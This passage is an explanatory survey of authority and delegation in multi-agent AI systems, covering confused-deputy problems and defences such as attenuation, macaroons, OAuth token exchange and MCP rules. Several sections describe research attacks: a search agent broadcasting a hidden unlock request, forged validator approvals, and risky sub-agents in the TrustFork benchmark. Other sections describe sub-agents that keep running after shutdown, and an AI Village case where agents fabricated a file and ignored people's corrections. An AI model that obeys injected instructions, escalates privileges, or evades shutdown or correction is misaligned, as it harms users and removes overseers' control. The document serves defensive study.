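Nobody granted a new permission at any step. The finance sub-agent could already make payments, presumably because other tasks require them. The read-only limit existed only in the meaning of the user's request, and the orchestrator left it out when it described the next task. A task description can easily omit restrictions on what the next agent should do.

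The credential could not have made up for the omission, because an ordinary token contains no information about the task. Surapani and colleagues call the result the transitive delegation problem, in which the final action comes with a valid login but is no longer tied to what the user authorised.

Details also get lost when nobody is attacking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference. The chatbot passes a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city.

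The report recommends replacing the summary with a form that has a field for each detail. The booking agent would then find two empty fields and ask for the missing details. Engineers at GitHub similarly attributed such failures to "missing structure, not model capability". One study cited in the report attributed roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents.

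A required form field for permitted operations might also have kept the invoice task within its limit, if the orchestrator had merely forgotten that limit. The field would protect less against manipulation, because the orchestrator fills in the form, and the message that led it to request a payment could also lead it to write "payments" in the field. To withstand manipulation, the limit has to be part of something the orchestrator cannot change, such as a read-only credential.

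### A search agent and a front door

An agent that lacks permission to do something can sometimes get it done by asking an agent that has permission. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated smart home on AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which each agent's messages go to all the others.

A user installs a web-browsing application from an outside source. It comes with a search agent whose built-in instructions the user cannot see. The user's home already has an agent that controls the locks. Whenever the user runs a search, the search agent also broadcasts a request to unlock the front door, and the lock agent unlocks it.

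| Actor | Rights it held | Check that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Application's author | Write the search agent's instructions | Nobody reviewed the instructions before installation |
| Search agent | Search the web; send messages to other agents | Nothing limited what it could ask other agents to do |
| Lock agent | Lock and unlock doors | It did not check whether the sender could make this request |

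The attack can also work through an honest search agent. In another version, Ji and colleagues placed the instructions in material that the agent retrieved, and the agent passed the request on. They also carried out the attack on the standard version of AutoGen and on a system in which agents message each other individually, so it does not require broadcasting.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside T_q, the smallest set of actions that the user's request q needs. Messages between agents count as actions. The search agent therefore escalated as soon as it sent its message, before the lock agent did anything, because no web search requires a message about a door. This definition is hard to apply because software rarely knows T_q in advance. A person can see that a search has nothing to do with a lock, but the set of actions needed to "prepare the house for guests"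 is much harder to write down.

The smart lock case is the requester variant of the confused deputy, with a program in place of Tymshare's customer. Checking the search agent's own rights would have stopped the lock agent, if the system reliably recorded who had sent the message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests why the lock agent didn't check. Developers generally don't train models to check the authority of whoever prompts them, and in these systems the prompt may come from another program.

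The same report describes a variation in which an agent that lacks a right starts a new agent that has it, then tells the new agent what to do. A rule about who may send requests to the lock agent would not prevent this, because the request would come from the new agent's parent. The system would also have to stop agents from creating others with more rights than they have.

### When a report counts as an approval

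With borrowed rights, a request goes to a more powerful agent. Authority can also pass in the other direction, when an orchestrator treats a sub-agent's report as the decision on what to do next.

Several groups tested this kind of trust in 2025. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov studied attacks that hijack the flow of control between agents, and reported their result in the title of their paper, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. Arora and colleagues looked for weak links under adversarial prompts, and He and colleagues attacked the messages that agents exchange. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) observe that safety tests of agents have usually scored whether an attack reaches its goal. This leaves out the decisions that the orchestrator made along the way.

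Agents can also mislead each other without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an episode from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. A Claude model looked for the list, found nothing and created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

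*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the false report is an approval. In the system tested, a Researcher agent gathers information, a Validator decides whether to approve an action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of emails. A Supervisor passes the work along in a fixed order. The test had three rounds and 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

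In one attack, a compromised program replaced the Validator and forged its approvals. Without further checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe action. With checks on the Executor, it carried out none, although it still received forged approvals. The 100% rate without those checks shows that the Executor had no protection of its own. It does not measure how easily a model is fooled, because the forgery did not involve a model.

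The checks combined a signature on each approval with a separate list of permitted actions. When the attacker held the signing key, only the list blocked unsafe actions, and it blocked all of them. TanStack's malicious packages had also carried valid signatures. In the main test, a perfect score was unsurprising because the list used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results. The researchers also wrote a list without those labels, and it too blocked every unsafe action.

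In the other attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that contained a forged approval. This caused no unsafe actions, even without the extra checks, because the Validator treated the claim as suspicious. But the forged approval also led the Validator to refuse 49.1% of the legitimate tasks. A filter that removed forged approvals cut this to 7.4%. With the filter, the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the Executor's checks stopped them. Safin and colleagues attribute the rise to the change in what the Validator had to consider, not to a weaker review. Every agent that used a model used the same version of Google's Gemma, so other models might treat forged approvals with more or less suspicion.

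### TrustFork: which sub-agent decides

Safin and colleagues gave their Executor a single approval to accept or reject. Mao and colleagues' TrustFork benchmark, published in September 2026, tests an orchestrator that has to choose between sub-agents. It has 1,890 tasks, 63 for each of 30 scenarios. The scenarios include a web page with injected instructions and a disk-cleaning add-on that deletes too much.

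In each task, the orchestrator directs four sub-agents. One has a private goal that makes it risky, and the other three serve the user. Depending on the task, the risky sub-agent ignores danger, follows the attack or tries to gain authority. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it can do harm only through a sub-agent.

Mao and colleagues tested 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw or Pi). A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and sub-agents. Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator had consulted as many sub-agents as the task required.

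When evidence from another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases, a simple average across 16 systems that ranged from 48.0% to 100%. This figure measures how orchestrators settle a conflict, not how often an attack succeeds. In the benchmark's own tally, the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 runs, less than 3% of the valid runs.

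With OpenCode, Moonshot's two Kimi models had the highest rates (92.0% and 100%) but the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low harm score can hide a poor process for deciding whom to trust.

When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer one was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The dangerous advice did not decide the outcome in all the remaining tasks. When orchestrators consulted all four sub-agents, they adopted an unsafe recommendation in 33.5% of the tasks that produced one, compared with 63.8% when they could choose to consult fewer.

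Consulting all the sub-agents did less to keep the risk from spreading to later steps. The share of tasks in which it spread fell by only five percentage points. The extra sub-agents supplied evidence both for and against the risky response. The share of tasks with evidence for it rose from 39.0% to 64.5%, and the share with evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2%.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In TrustFork, the risky response was still favoured in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from the orchestrator's own model family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family.

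The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the correction arrived before the first action, and in 56.5% when it arrived later, even though the orchestrator eventually changed its decision. Once a sub-agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

### Swapped labels

The harness labels each sub-agent for the orchestrator with details such as its model, whether that model is in the expensive or cheap tier, and whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator. An attacker may be able to falsify these labels, so TrustFork shows true labels in some tasks, false ones in others and none in the rest.

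Reversing the family labels had the largest effect. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%. The effect on actions was smaller. The risky response governed what the system did in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. Exchanging the names of two models increased how often the risky sub-agent received work, from 64.2% of tasks to 79.1%.

Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone, but their design does not fully separate the effect of the labels from that of the models behind them. The sub-agents came from four different pools of models. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for each combination of seven label settings, three private goals and three rules about how many sub-agents to consult, which is too few to repeat each combination with all four pools. In the three examples the paper compares side by side, the pool changes along with the label.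 Labels probably do matter, since the family effect appeared in every system where the researchers could compare the two displays, but the size of that effect is less certain.

### The defences tested in TrustFork

Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, certified the labels as genuine, or required a check before any action. The scores below measure harm at the end of a task, from 0 (safe) to 100 (severe and lasting):

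| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels certified | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels was the most consistent defence across the benchmark's eight measures, improving 20 of the 24 results, but final harm rose slightly with two of the three harnesses. Certifying the labels increased harm with all three. A certificate can prove which model a sub-agent uses, but the genuine model in this test had a harmful goal. Mao and colleagues think the certificate made it more credible.

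Requiring a check improved six of the eight measures with OpenCode and Pi, but only two with OpenClaw. OpenClaw often failed to deliver the evidence a check would need. A safer response reached the orchestrator in 20.0% of OpenClaw's tasks, compared with 65.6% of OpenCode's. The check also increased the time per task with OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. The published results for the defences do not include the measure behind the 72.0% figure, so it is unknown whether any defence would have lowered it.

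### How far the TrustFork results reach

Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs. Two experts rescored 96 of them without seeing its verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. The model matched the experts in 92.7% of cases on whether a risky sub-agent had kept its authority after a contradiction. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72 out of a possible 1. This is good agreement, but the model still made about seven errors in 96 runs. Errors at that rate could considerably change the totals for an event counted in fewer than 3% of runs.

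The eight orchestrators came from four companies: OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Mao and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models and did not use Claude Code as a harness, so their results don't establish how Anthropic's or Google's products would behave. Every task included a risky sub-agent, which most real tasks presumably do not.

### Sub-agents that outlast their supervisor

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running after someone shuts down the orchestrator that started them. That person may expect the sub-agents to have stopped too. The sub-agents still have their tools and credentials, but nobody is supervising their work or watching the results, and everyone may have forgotten that they exist.

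The report recommends that an orchestrator pass the order to stop on to its sub-agents when it shuts down. This fails if the orchestrator crashes before sending it, so the report also suggests giving each sub-agent a fixed lifespan and capping how many can run at once. A short lifespan may interrupt useful work, but it takes effect even if the orchestrator has crashed.

Stopping every agent may still not stop every action. *Stop Means Stop* (Sajjad Khan, 2026; not the Khan who studied Cline) tested the stop controls of six widely used toolkits for building agents, including Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to the AutoGen system in the smart-lock demonstration. It found that a tool could complete an action after the system had reported the run cancelled. The tests involved tools rather than sub-agents, but sub-agents also act through tools, so an order to stop has to reach those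 tools.

Pausing for approval had a related weakness. In all five toolkits that could ask a person before acting, the pause stopped only the branch of work that had asked for approval. A parallel branch could complete an action before the person clicked "reject". When Khan ran live models on unmodified toolkits, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not happen in ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time. An outside gate that every action had to pass blocked all the failures he measured, but it works only if no action can bypass it.

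A sub-agent can also outlast a correction. Cai and colleagues describe a sub-agent b that copies the memory of its parent a at time t₀, so that

m(b) = m(a) at t₀.

If the parent later finds and deletes a hostile instruction, the sub-agent still has its copy and may act on it. Likewise, if a user changes their mind after the sub-agent has started, the sub-agent may still act on the original request. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawn items, which each sub-agent would have to check before relying on its copy.

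In OpenClaw, a compromised sub-agent could shut down another sub-agent with the same parent. If the second sub-agent was checking the work for safety, the check would end without the orchestrator deciding to end it. Cai and colleagues propose that only an agent's direct parent, the main orchestrator or an explicitly authorised agent should be able to stop it.

### Laboratory results and public incidents

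The attacks on OpenClaw, the smart lock, the email database and the TrustFork workspaces all took place in test systems. AI Village was open to the public, but nobody was attacking it, and its agents wasted time without gaining any authority.

The number of public incidents in which one agent gained authority through another is not known. The closest count is Sajjad Khan's collection of 13 public incidents from three issue trackers, which he treats as a minimum. In these incidents, actions ran twice or continued after a cancellation, which shows that stop controls fail in real use. None of them involved one agent misleading another, so 13 can't be used as the total.

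The lack of known cases may be partly because few organisations had built such systems. Gradient Institute consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Many organisations had several agents but had not connected them. The main exception was coding tools, which already started sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Some customer-service systems passed a request from one agent to another, but they usually included the full original context, so a limit was less likely to be lost.

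Incidents may also be hard to recognise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the information needed to reconstruct a failure is often spread across several agents, and that agents sometimes share one service account. In the invoice example, the payment service's log would show a valid payment from an authorised program. An investigator would also need the orchestrator's records to learn that the user had asked only for a summary.

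## Delegation in which authority can only shrink

In the invoice example, the payment service paid because the finance sub-agent's own credential allowed payments. Under a stricter rule, an actor can use a right only if it has that right itself and also received it with the request. If R is the actor's own set of rights and P is the set passed to it, its effective authority for that request is

R ∩ P.

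The user who wanted a summary passed on only the right to read invoices. R includes making payments but P does not, so the payment service would refuse a payment request.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, states the same rule for longer chains. K₀ is the set of rights held by whoever starts the task, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets that the later actors receive. The last actor may use only

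K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

Each further delegation can remove rights from this set but can't add any, a property called attenuation. Tallam also applies attenuation to time, so a delegated right expires no later than the right it came from.

The rule only preserves limits that somebody has already set. If a user who is allowed to make payments passes all their rights to the orchestrator, every set in the chain may include payments, in which case the intersection does too. The user, or software working for them, has to limit the grant to what the task needs first.

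### What the stranger can still reach

In the hypothetical project with the triage bot and the release job, the result depends on whom the system places at the start of the chain:

| Start of the chain | Triage bot may | Release job may | Stranger's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Read the public project and its issues | Publish nothing | Nothing beyond their own permissions |
| Project's owners | Read the project and its issues; save files | Read the saved files; publish new versions | Whatever the bot's files can make the release job publish |

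If the delegation chain starts with the stranger who made the request, the bot is limited to the stranger's rights, which makes it useless. If the chain starts with the bot's owners, the stranger isn't in it, so the stranger's lack of rights doesn't limit what the bot can do.

The TanStack attack had this form. The attacker was not among those who delegated authority to the release run, so limiting the run to the rights they all shared would still have allowed it to publish.

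Attenuation can still limit the damage. If the owners let the release job publish only one package, the stranger can't use that job to publish another.

### Java's check of every caller

In the 1990s, Java applied the intersection rule inside a single program. At the time, web browsers ran small downloaded programs, called applets, alongside Java's own trusted code. An applet could call a trusted procedure that had more rights than the applet, which made the procedure a potential confused deputy.

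While a program runs, the computer keeps a call stack, a list of the procedures that have started and not yet finished. Before a dangerous operation, such as opening a file, Java searched this list for a caller without the necessary right. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe the search, which runs from the newest caller to the oldest:

1. If the local policy forbids a caller to use the resource, the search stops and Java refuses the operation.
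2. If a permitted caller has explicitly enabled its own right to the resource, the search stops and Java allows the operation.
3. If the search reaches the end of the list, Netscape's version refuses, while Sun's and Microsoft's versions allow the operation.

In Sun's version, a search reaches the end only if every caller had the right. So the rule of thumb in Sun's specification, *Java Security Architecture*, is that code runs with only the permissions that all the callers share.

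At Tymshare, this check would have protected the billing file. The compiler's licence covered BILL, but the search would have continued to the customer's program, which had no right to write to that file, and the write would have been refused. The check would also have prevented the compiler from recording its statistics, because the customer had no right to write to STAT either.

The second step of the search exists for such cases. The compiler could enable its own right just before writing to STAT and drop it afterwards, much as Tymshare's compiler was changed to "switch hats". The search would then never reach the customer. But if a programmer enabled the right before opening a file the customer had named, Hardy's original fault would return.

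Java's own library needed many of these exceptions. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), a proposal to disable the mechanism, gives the example of a program that asks for the local time. The library must use its own permission to read a time-zone file that the program may not be allowed to read. More than 1,200 library procedures had to raise their privileges in this way, and a mistake in any of them could have created a confused deputy.

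### Macaroons: restrictions that a holder cannot remove

Stack inspection works when one system has a record of every caller. If the actors are services on different machines, each request has to include its own limits. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential, called a macaroon, that contains its own restrictions, known as caveats. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat and pass on the narrower version without contacting the service that issued it.

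The protection comes from a chain of signatures calculated with HMAC, a function that turns a message and a secret key into a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

Birgisson and colleagues use the example of a service that stores data in numbered chunks. Suppose this service gives an orchestrator full access. The orchestrator restricts the macaroon to chunks 100 to 500 and gives it to sub-agent A, which restricts it to reading and gives it to sub-agent B. K is a key that only the storage service knows, and n is a random identifier:

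| Holder | Caveats | Signature in the macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None | s₀ = HMAC(K, n) |
| Sub-agent A | Chunks 100 to 500 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500") |
| Sub-agent B | Chunks 100 to 500; read only | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only") |

Each signature is the key for the next one. A macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature. When B makes a request, the storage service recalculates the signatures from K and compares the last one with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

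If B deletes "read only", the remaining text needs the signature s₁, which B never received and can't calculate from s₂. B can add a caveat that permits chunks 100 to 900, but B gains nothing because the request must also satisfy the earlier caveat.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that the user is logged in or that an abuse-detection service has approved the request. This type of caveat makes the credential depend on conditions that the storage service cannot check itself.

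Only the target service can verify a basic macaroon, because verification requires that service's secret key. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and outline a public-key variant that avoids it. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons, although macaroons can carry ordinary OAuth fields as caveats.

The orchestrator also has to choose the caveats. If a stranger's message misleads it, it may add none and pass on all the authority it has. It cannot pass on more than that, so the user can protect the invoice task by giving the orchestrator a read-only macaroon at the start.

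This protection fails if the finance sub-agent keeps a separate credential for payments. A macaroon can't take away rights that its receiver got elsewhere, so the sub-agent could present the other credential instead. To prevent this, the payment service would have to require a credential derived from the user's grant and refuse one that only identifies the sub-agent.

### OAuth token exchange

Many online services already use OAuth tokens, and an extension called token exchange adapts them to chains of programs. An actor sends the token it received to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and requests a new one to use at the next service. The new token can name both the user and the program acting for them. In the invoice example, it could name Alice as the user, the finance sub-agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier actor.

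The payment service can then check Alice's rights as well as the sub-agent's, which it couldn't do if the sub-agent presented only its own login. This helps against the requester variant of the confused deputy, in which the person making the request lacks the right to do what they're asking for.

The standard requires services to base access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat the record of earlier actors as information only. It doesn't require each actor to sign its own step, so an investigator could use the record to see that the orchestrator was involved only if the authorisation server had preserved it correctly.

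Token exchange permits attenuation but doesn't enforce it. The actor asks for certain scopes, which are named permissions, and the authorisation server decides whether to grant them. Tallam points out that the new token can include scopes that an earlier actor in the chain never had. A macaroon's signatures prevent this, but token exchange prevents it only if the organisation configures its authorisation server to do so.

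Several proposals would make the record more reliable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path across several exchanges. They define six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain each discloses. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), a draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website, applies the same approach to agents that call tools and other agents.

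*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of OAuth token represent these relationships inconsistently. All three documents are drafts, so developers can't yet assume that another company's services will be able to process the chains those drafts describe.

### Tokens for one holder or one service

The IETF's *RFC 9449* defines DPoP, a scheme that ties an OAuth token to its holder. The token identifies a public key, and the holder signs a proof with the matching private key for each request.

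Organisations can also bind a token to the service that should receive it. If an agent sends its calendar token to a malicious tool, the tool can't use that token at the payment service, which rejects tokens issued for other services.

Neither restriction limits what the rightful holder can do at the right service, and both offer little protection when an attacker controls the holder. At TanStack, the attacker's code ran inside the release job and requested a publishing credential as that job. Tying the credential to a key on the same machine would have helped only if the malicious code couldn't use the key.

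### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client connects an agent to them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with it. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) notes that a typical deployment has more than two parties and may involve several clients and servers.

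The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026), make authorisation optional. Developers who include it for web connections are supposed to follow the specification, while programs that communicate through a local channel take their credentials from the machine's environment.

The strongest requirements concern which server a token is for. A client must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing the client's token to another service. If a server needs data from a calendar service, for example, it must use a separate token issued by that service's authorisation server.

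This prevents a token from being passed on further than intended. But if the second token belongs to a service account shared by all users, the calendar service can't identify which user made the request. The MCP server then has to apply each user's limits itself, and may become a confused deputy if it doesn't.

The specification uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, in which an attacker exploits a server that relays requests to other services and obtains a token without the user's consent. The specification's remedy is to ask the user to approve each newly registered client. This wouldn't help if the user had approved an honest client and a stranger's text later misled the agent.

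Authority can also grow during a session. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a scope, the client should normally ask for a new token covering both the scopes it requested before and the newly required ones. For example, an agent that began by reading files may ask to write one. If it gets the new token, it can do both in later requests to that server. Only the authorisation server can issue the larger token, so the agent can't enlarge its authority alone, but the specification lets the authorisation server decide whether to consult the user.

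The tokens are ordinary bearer tokens, and the specification's list of standards includes neither token exchange nor DPoP. Optional extensions may give a particular product stronger protection than the core specification requires.

Actual deployments may have less. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

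### The broker in *Delegation Without Trust*

*Delegation Without Trust*, published in August 2026, tests a system that combines several of these defences. Its starting assumption is that an attacker may completely control what an agent's model produces. The paper derives eight requirements for keeping such an agent within its delegated authority, and grades the MCP specification against them:

| Requirement | What the system must do | MCP specification |
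|---|---|---|
| Delegation-chain integrity | Trace each actor's authority to a person's grant | Partial |
| Attenuation | Let a handover narrow authority but never widen it | Absent |
| Holder-bound credentials | Make a stolen token useless to the thief | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | Issue credentials that soon expire | Present |
| Rotation | Replace keys and secrets automatically | Inconsistent grades |
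| Revocation | Make cancellations take effect promptly | Inconsistent grades |
| Audit | Link every privileged action to a delegation chain | Inconsistent grades |
| Enforcement outside the model | Let separate software make the decision | Partial |

The paper grades MCP inconsistently on rotation, revocation and audit. One comparison marks the first two as partial and audit as absent, while another marks the first two as absent and audit as partial. The grade for short lifetimes is generous, because the MCP specification recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

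The other three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. The researchers ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its specification. Inspection can show that a framework has no built-in check, but not how a company's finished product behaves, because developers can add their own checks.

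The researchers then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the smaller task, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks the token on every tool call, without consulting a model.

In a simulation of 2,000 delegations, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary bearer token could reach all 8,100 actions possible in the environment. With the broker, it could reach a mean of 1.5.

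Both figures follow largely from the design of the test. The bearer token allowed every action in the environment, and 1.5 was the average size of the delegated tasks. Doubling the number of those actions would double the first figure and leave the second unchanged. The result confirms that the broker enforced narrow grants correctly, but it doesn't show that a real organisation could choose grants that narrow and still get its work done.

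The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. As expected, it failed when an attacker could present both a stolen token and the victim's identity credential. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. Maintaining the broker and the identity system behind it would probably be a much greater burden than the delay.

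The evidence has other limits. Dantuluri and Sundi, who wrote the paper, work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker they tested, connected it to any of the four frameworks or tried it with a live model.

### Confused deputies inside the permitted task

Tallam claims that attenuation "forecloses the classical Confused Deputy problem" because the caller's rights limit the deputy's. The claim holds for some of the earlier cases:

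| Request | Result under the intersection rule |
|---|---|
| Customer names BILL as the output file | Refused, because the customer can't write to BILL |
| Compiler records statistics in STAT | Also refused, unless the system makes an exception |
| Employee asks an agent for everyone's salary | Refused, because the employee can't read the salaries |
| User asks for an inbox summary, and a stranger's message makes the agent forward mail | Refused if the grant covers only reading; allowed if it includes all the user's rights |
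| User asks for a reply to a message, and the agent sends it to the wrong person | Allowed, if the grant covers sending mail to anyone |

In the last case, the agent needs the right to send mail, and everyone in the chain has it. The sub-agent stays within its authority but uses it for a purpose the user didn't intend. Attenuation doesn't stop this misuse because it only prevents uses outside the delegated task.

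*Delegation Without Trust* reports that its broker blocked the confused-deputy attack. The broker can block only actions that a token doesn't permit, so the blocked action must have been outside the delegated task. The paper's definition of the attack also includes misuse within the task, which the result doesn't cover.

Finer limits on a right leave fewer ways to misuse it. Tallam lets each right include conditions on the details of an action, so a grant could allow mail only to the person who wrote the original message. This would stop the misdirected reply. But for a task such as arranging a meeting, the user may not know all the recipients in advance, and an approved recipient can still receive the wrong attachment.

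A series of permitted actions can also do harm that no single action does. An agent with the right to read a confidential file and send mail could leak the file by emailing it. Tallam's design has a separate rule that can forbid outside messages once an agent has read something confidential. That rule depends on what has happened during the session, so an intersection of rights can't replace it. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting such combinations is one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

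They also note that delegation doesn't always form a simple chain. Two users may give tasks to separate agents that both report to a third agent, which then acts on the combined results. Limiting the third agent to the rights both users share would be safe, but could block work that either user could have requested alone. Giving it all the rights of both would let one user benefit from rights that only the other has, which is how authority laundering works.

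### Listing a task's needs in advance

Attenuation requires someone to decide which rights a task needs. That is hard when an agent chooses its tools as it works. Omitting one necessary right can stop the whole task, and users may respond by granting every right.

This happened with Java. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) explains why Java's maintainers decided to retire the Security Manager, which carried out the caller checks. A developer who wanted only to restrict which files a program could read also had to list every other protected operation the program used, because Java couldn't apply the checks to only some resources.

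Checking every caller made the lists longer, because an application needed every right that its libraries needed, even rights it didn't otherwise use. A library's programmer could avoid this with an exception like the one for the time-zone file, but most developers were unwilling to do the work of writing such exceptions safely. The easiest solution was to grant all permissions. According to Mullan and Buckley, most of the few applications that used the Security Manager did that, and Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager.

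Java's experience is a warning for agent systems, but the two cases differ. Much of the original reason for Java's checks disappeared when browsers stopped running applets. Java's rules also had to cover hundreds of places in its library, while an agent's grant may consist of a few broader actions, such as reading an inbox or making a payment. Users can understand these more easily, but each one leaves more room for misuse.

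One reply to the objection is to start with a small grant and add to it when the agent needs more. MCP does this with larger tokens. *Delegation Without Trust* describes a similar system, Progent, in which the set of permitted actions can only shrink unless the user explicitly approves an increase. But a person who must approve many requests may stop reading them carefully, and a misled agent can ask for a right just as an honest one can.

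With macaroons, each actor can instead narrow the grant when it hands over part of the task. The orchestrator doesn't need a complete list at the start, because by the time it asks a sub-agent to read one file, it knows which file. This limits the sub-agents' rights, but the orchestrator still needs enough authority for everything it might delegate.

Software could also work out the limits from the user's request. *Delegation Without Trust* describes PAuth, which does this and lets a service check whether a value in a request came from the authorised task or from injected text. This approach would work better for an instruction to pay a particular invoice than for one to "prepare the house for guests", which leaves most decisions to the agent.

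Java's maintainers recommend setting broader limits outside the program, with containers or operating system restrictions. These limits can keep an agent away from the network or most of a machine's files without anyone having to list every operation. But they can't distinguish a payment the user wanted from one a stranger suggested if both go to the same service.

All of these approaches need services that accept narrow grants. *Delegation Without Trust* cites AC4A, a proposal for finer permissions based on the premise that agents' access to online services is usually all-or-nothing. Cline's nightly releases had the same problem because the two extension stores offered no token limited to a single extension.

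## Tracking who influenced an action

Java's check of every caller covered only procedures still running. Once a procedure finished, it dropped off the call stack, even if it had supplied the value the next operation would use. Build pipelines have the same gap on a larger scale. An early job can write a file, fill a cache or send a message and then end. The later job that uses the result then has no caller to check.

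### Rights that depend on what has already run

Abadi and Fournet's *Access Control based on Execution History* describes the gap with three pieces of code. A calls B, B returns, and A then calls C. The call to C may depend on what B did, but B is no longer on the stack. In one example, a trusted program calls an untrusted plug-in to get the name of a temporary file to delete, and the plug-in returns the name of a password file. When the program deletes that file, only trusted code is on the stack, so the check allows the deletion.

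In their alternative, the system keeps a set of current rights, R, for each running program. Each piece of code also has a fixed set of rights, S, which typically depends on where the code came from. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system replaces R with

R ∩ S.

Unlike in stack inspection, the program here doesn't regain its lost rights when the plug-in returns. The plug-in has no right to delete files, so once it has run, the program can't delete any either, including the password file.

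Programmers often have good reason to let a program continue after it runs untrusted code, and a construct called Accept lets them restore its rights. The program runs the untrusted code, checks the result and then regains its earlier rights. In the example, it could check that the file is in the temporary directory. Whoever writes the Accept is responsible for that check, which gives auditors a specific place to look.

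Without an Accept, the rule can block harmless work. If the plug-in had only chosen a colour for the screen, the program would still have lost the right to delete its own temporary files. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann say the method is safe but may stop authorised code from running.

Abadi and Fournet also keep the history for a single thread or process, so the hypothetical triage bot's history ends when the bot saves its notes and stops. The release job can detect that a stranger influenced the notes only if the file itself carries a mark.

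### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba proposed such marks in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. He gave every program and every file an integrity level, written here as I(program) and I(file). Under his strict policy, a program may read a file only if

I(program) ≤ I(file),

and may change a file only if

I(file) ≤ I(program).

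The rule on changes stops a less trusted program from directly damaging a more trusted file. The rule on reading stops it from causing that damage indirectly, by planting bad data for a more trusted program to read.

A variant, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything. After each read, the program's level becomes

min(I(program), I(file)),

so it falls to the level of the least trusted data the program has read. The rule on changes stays the same. Biba proved that under either policy, no chain of reads and changes can carry information from a file into one with a higher level.

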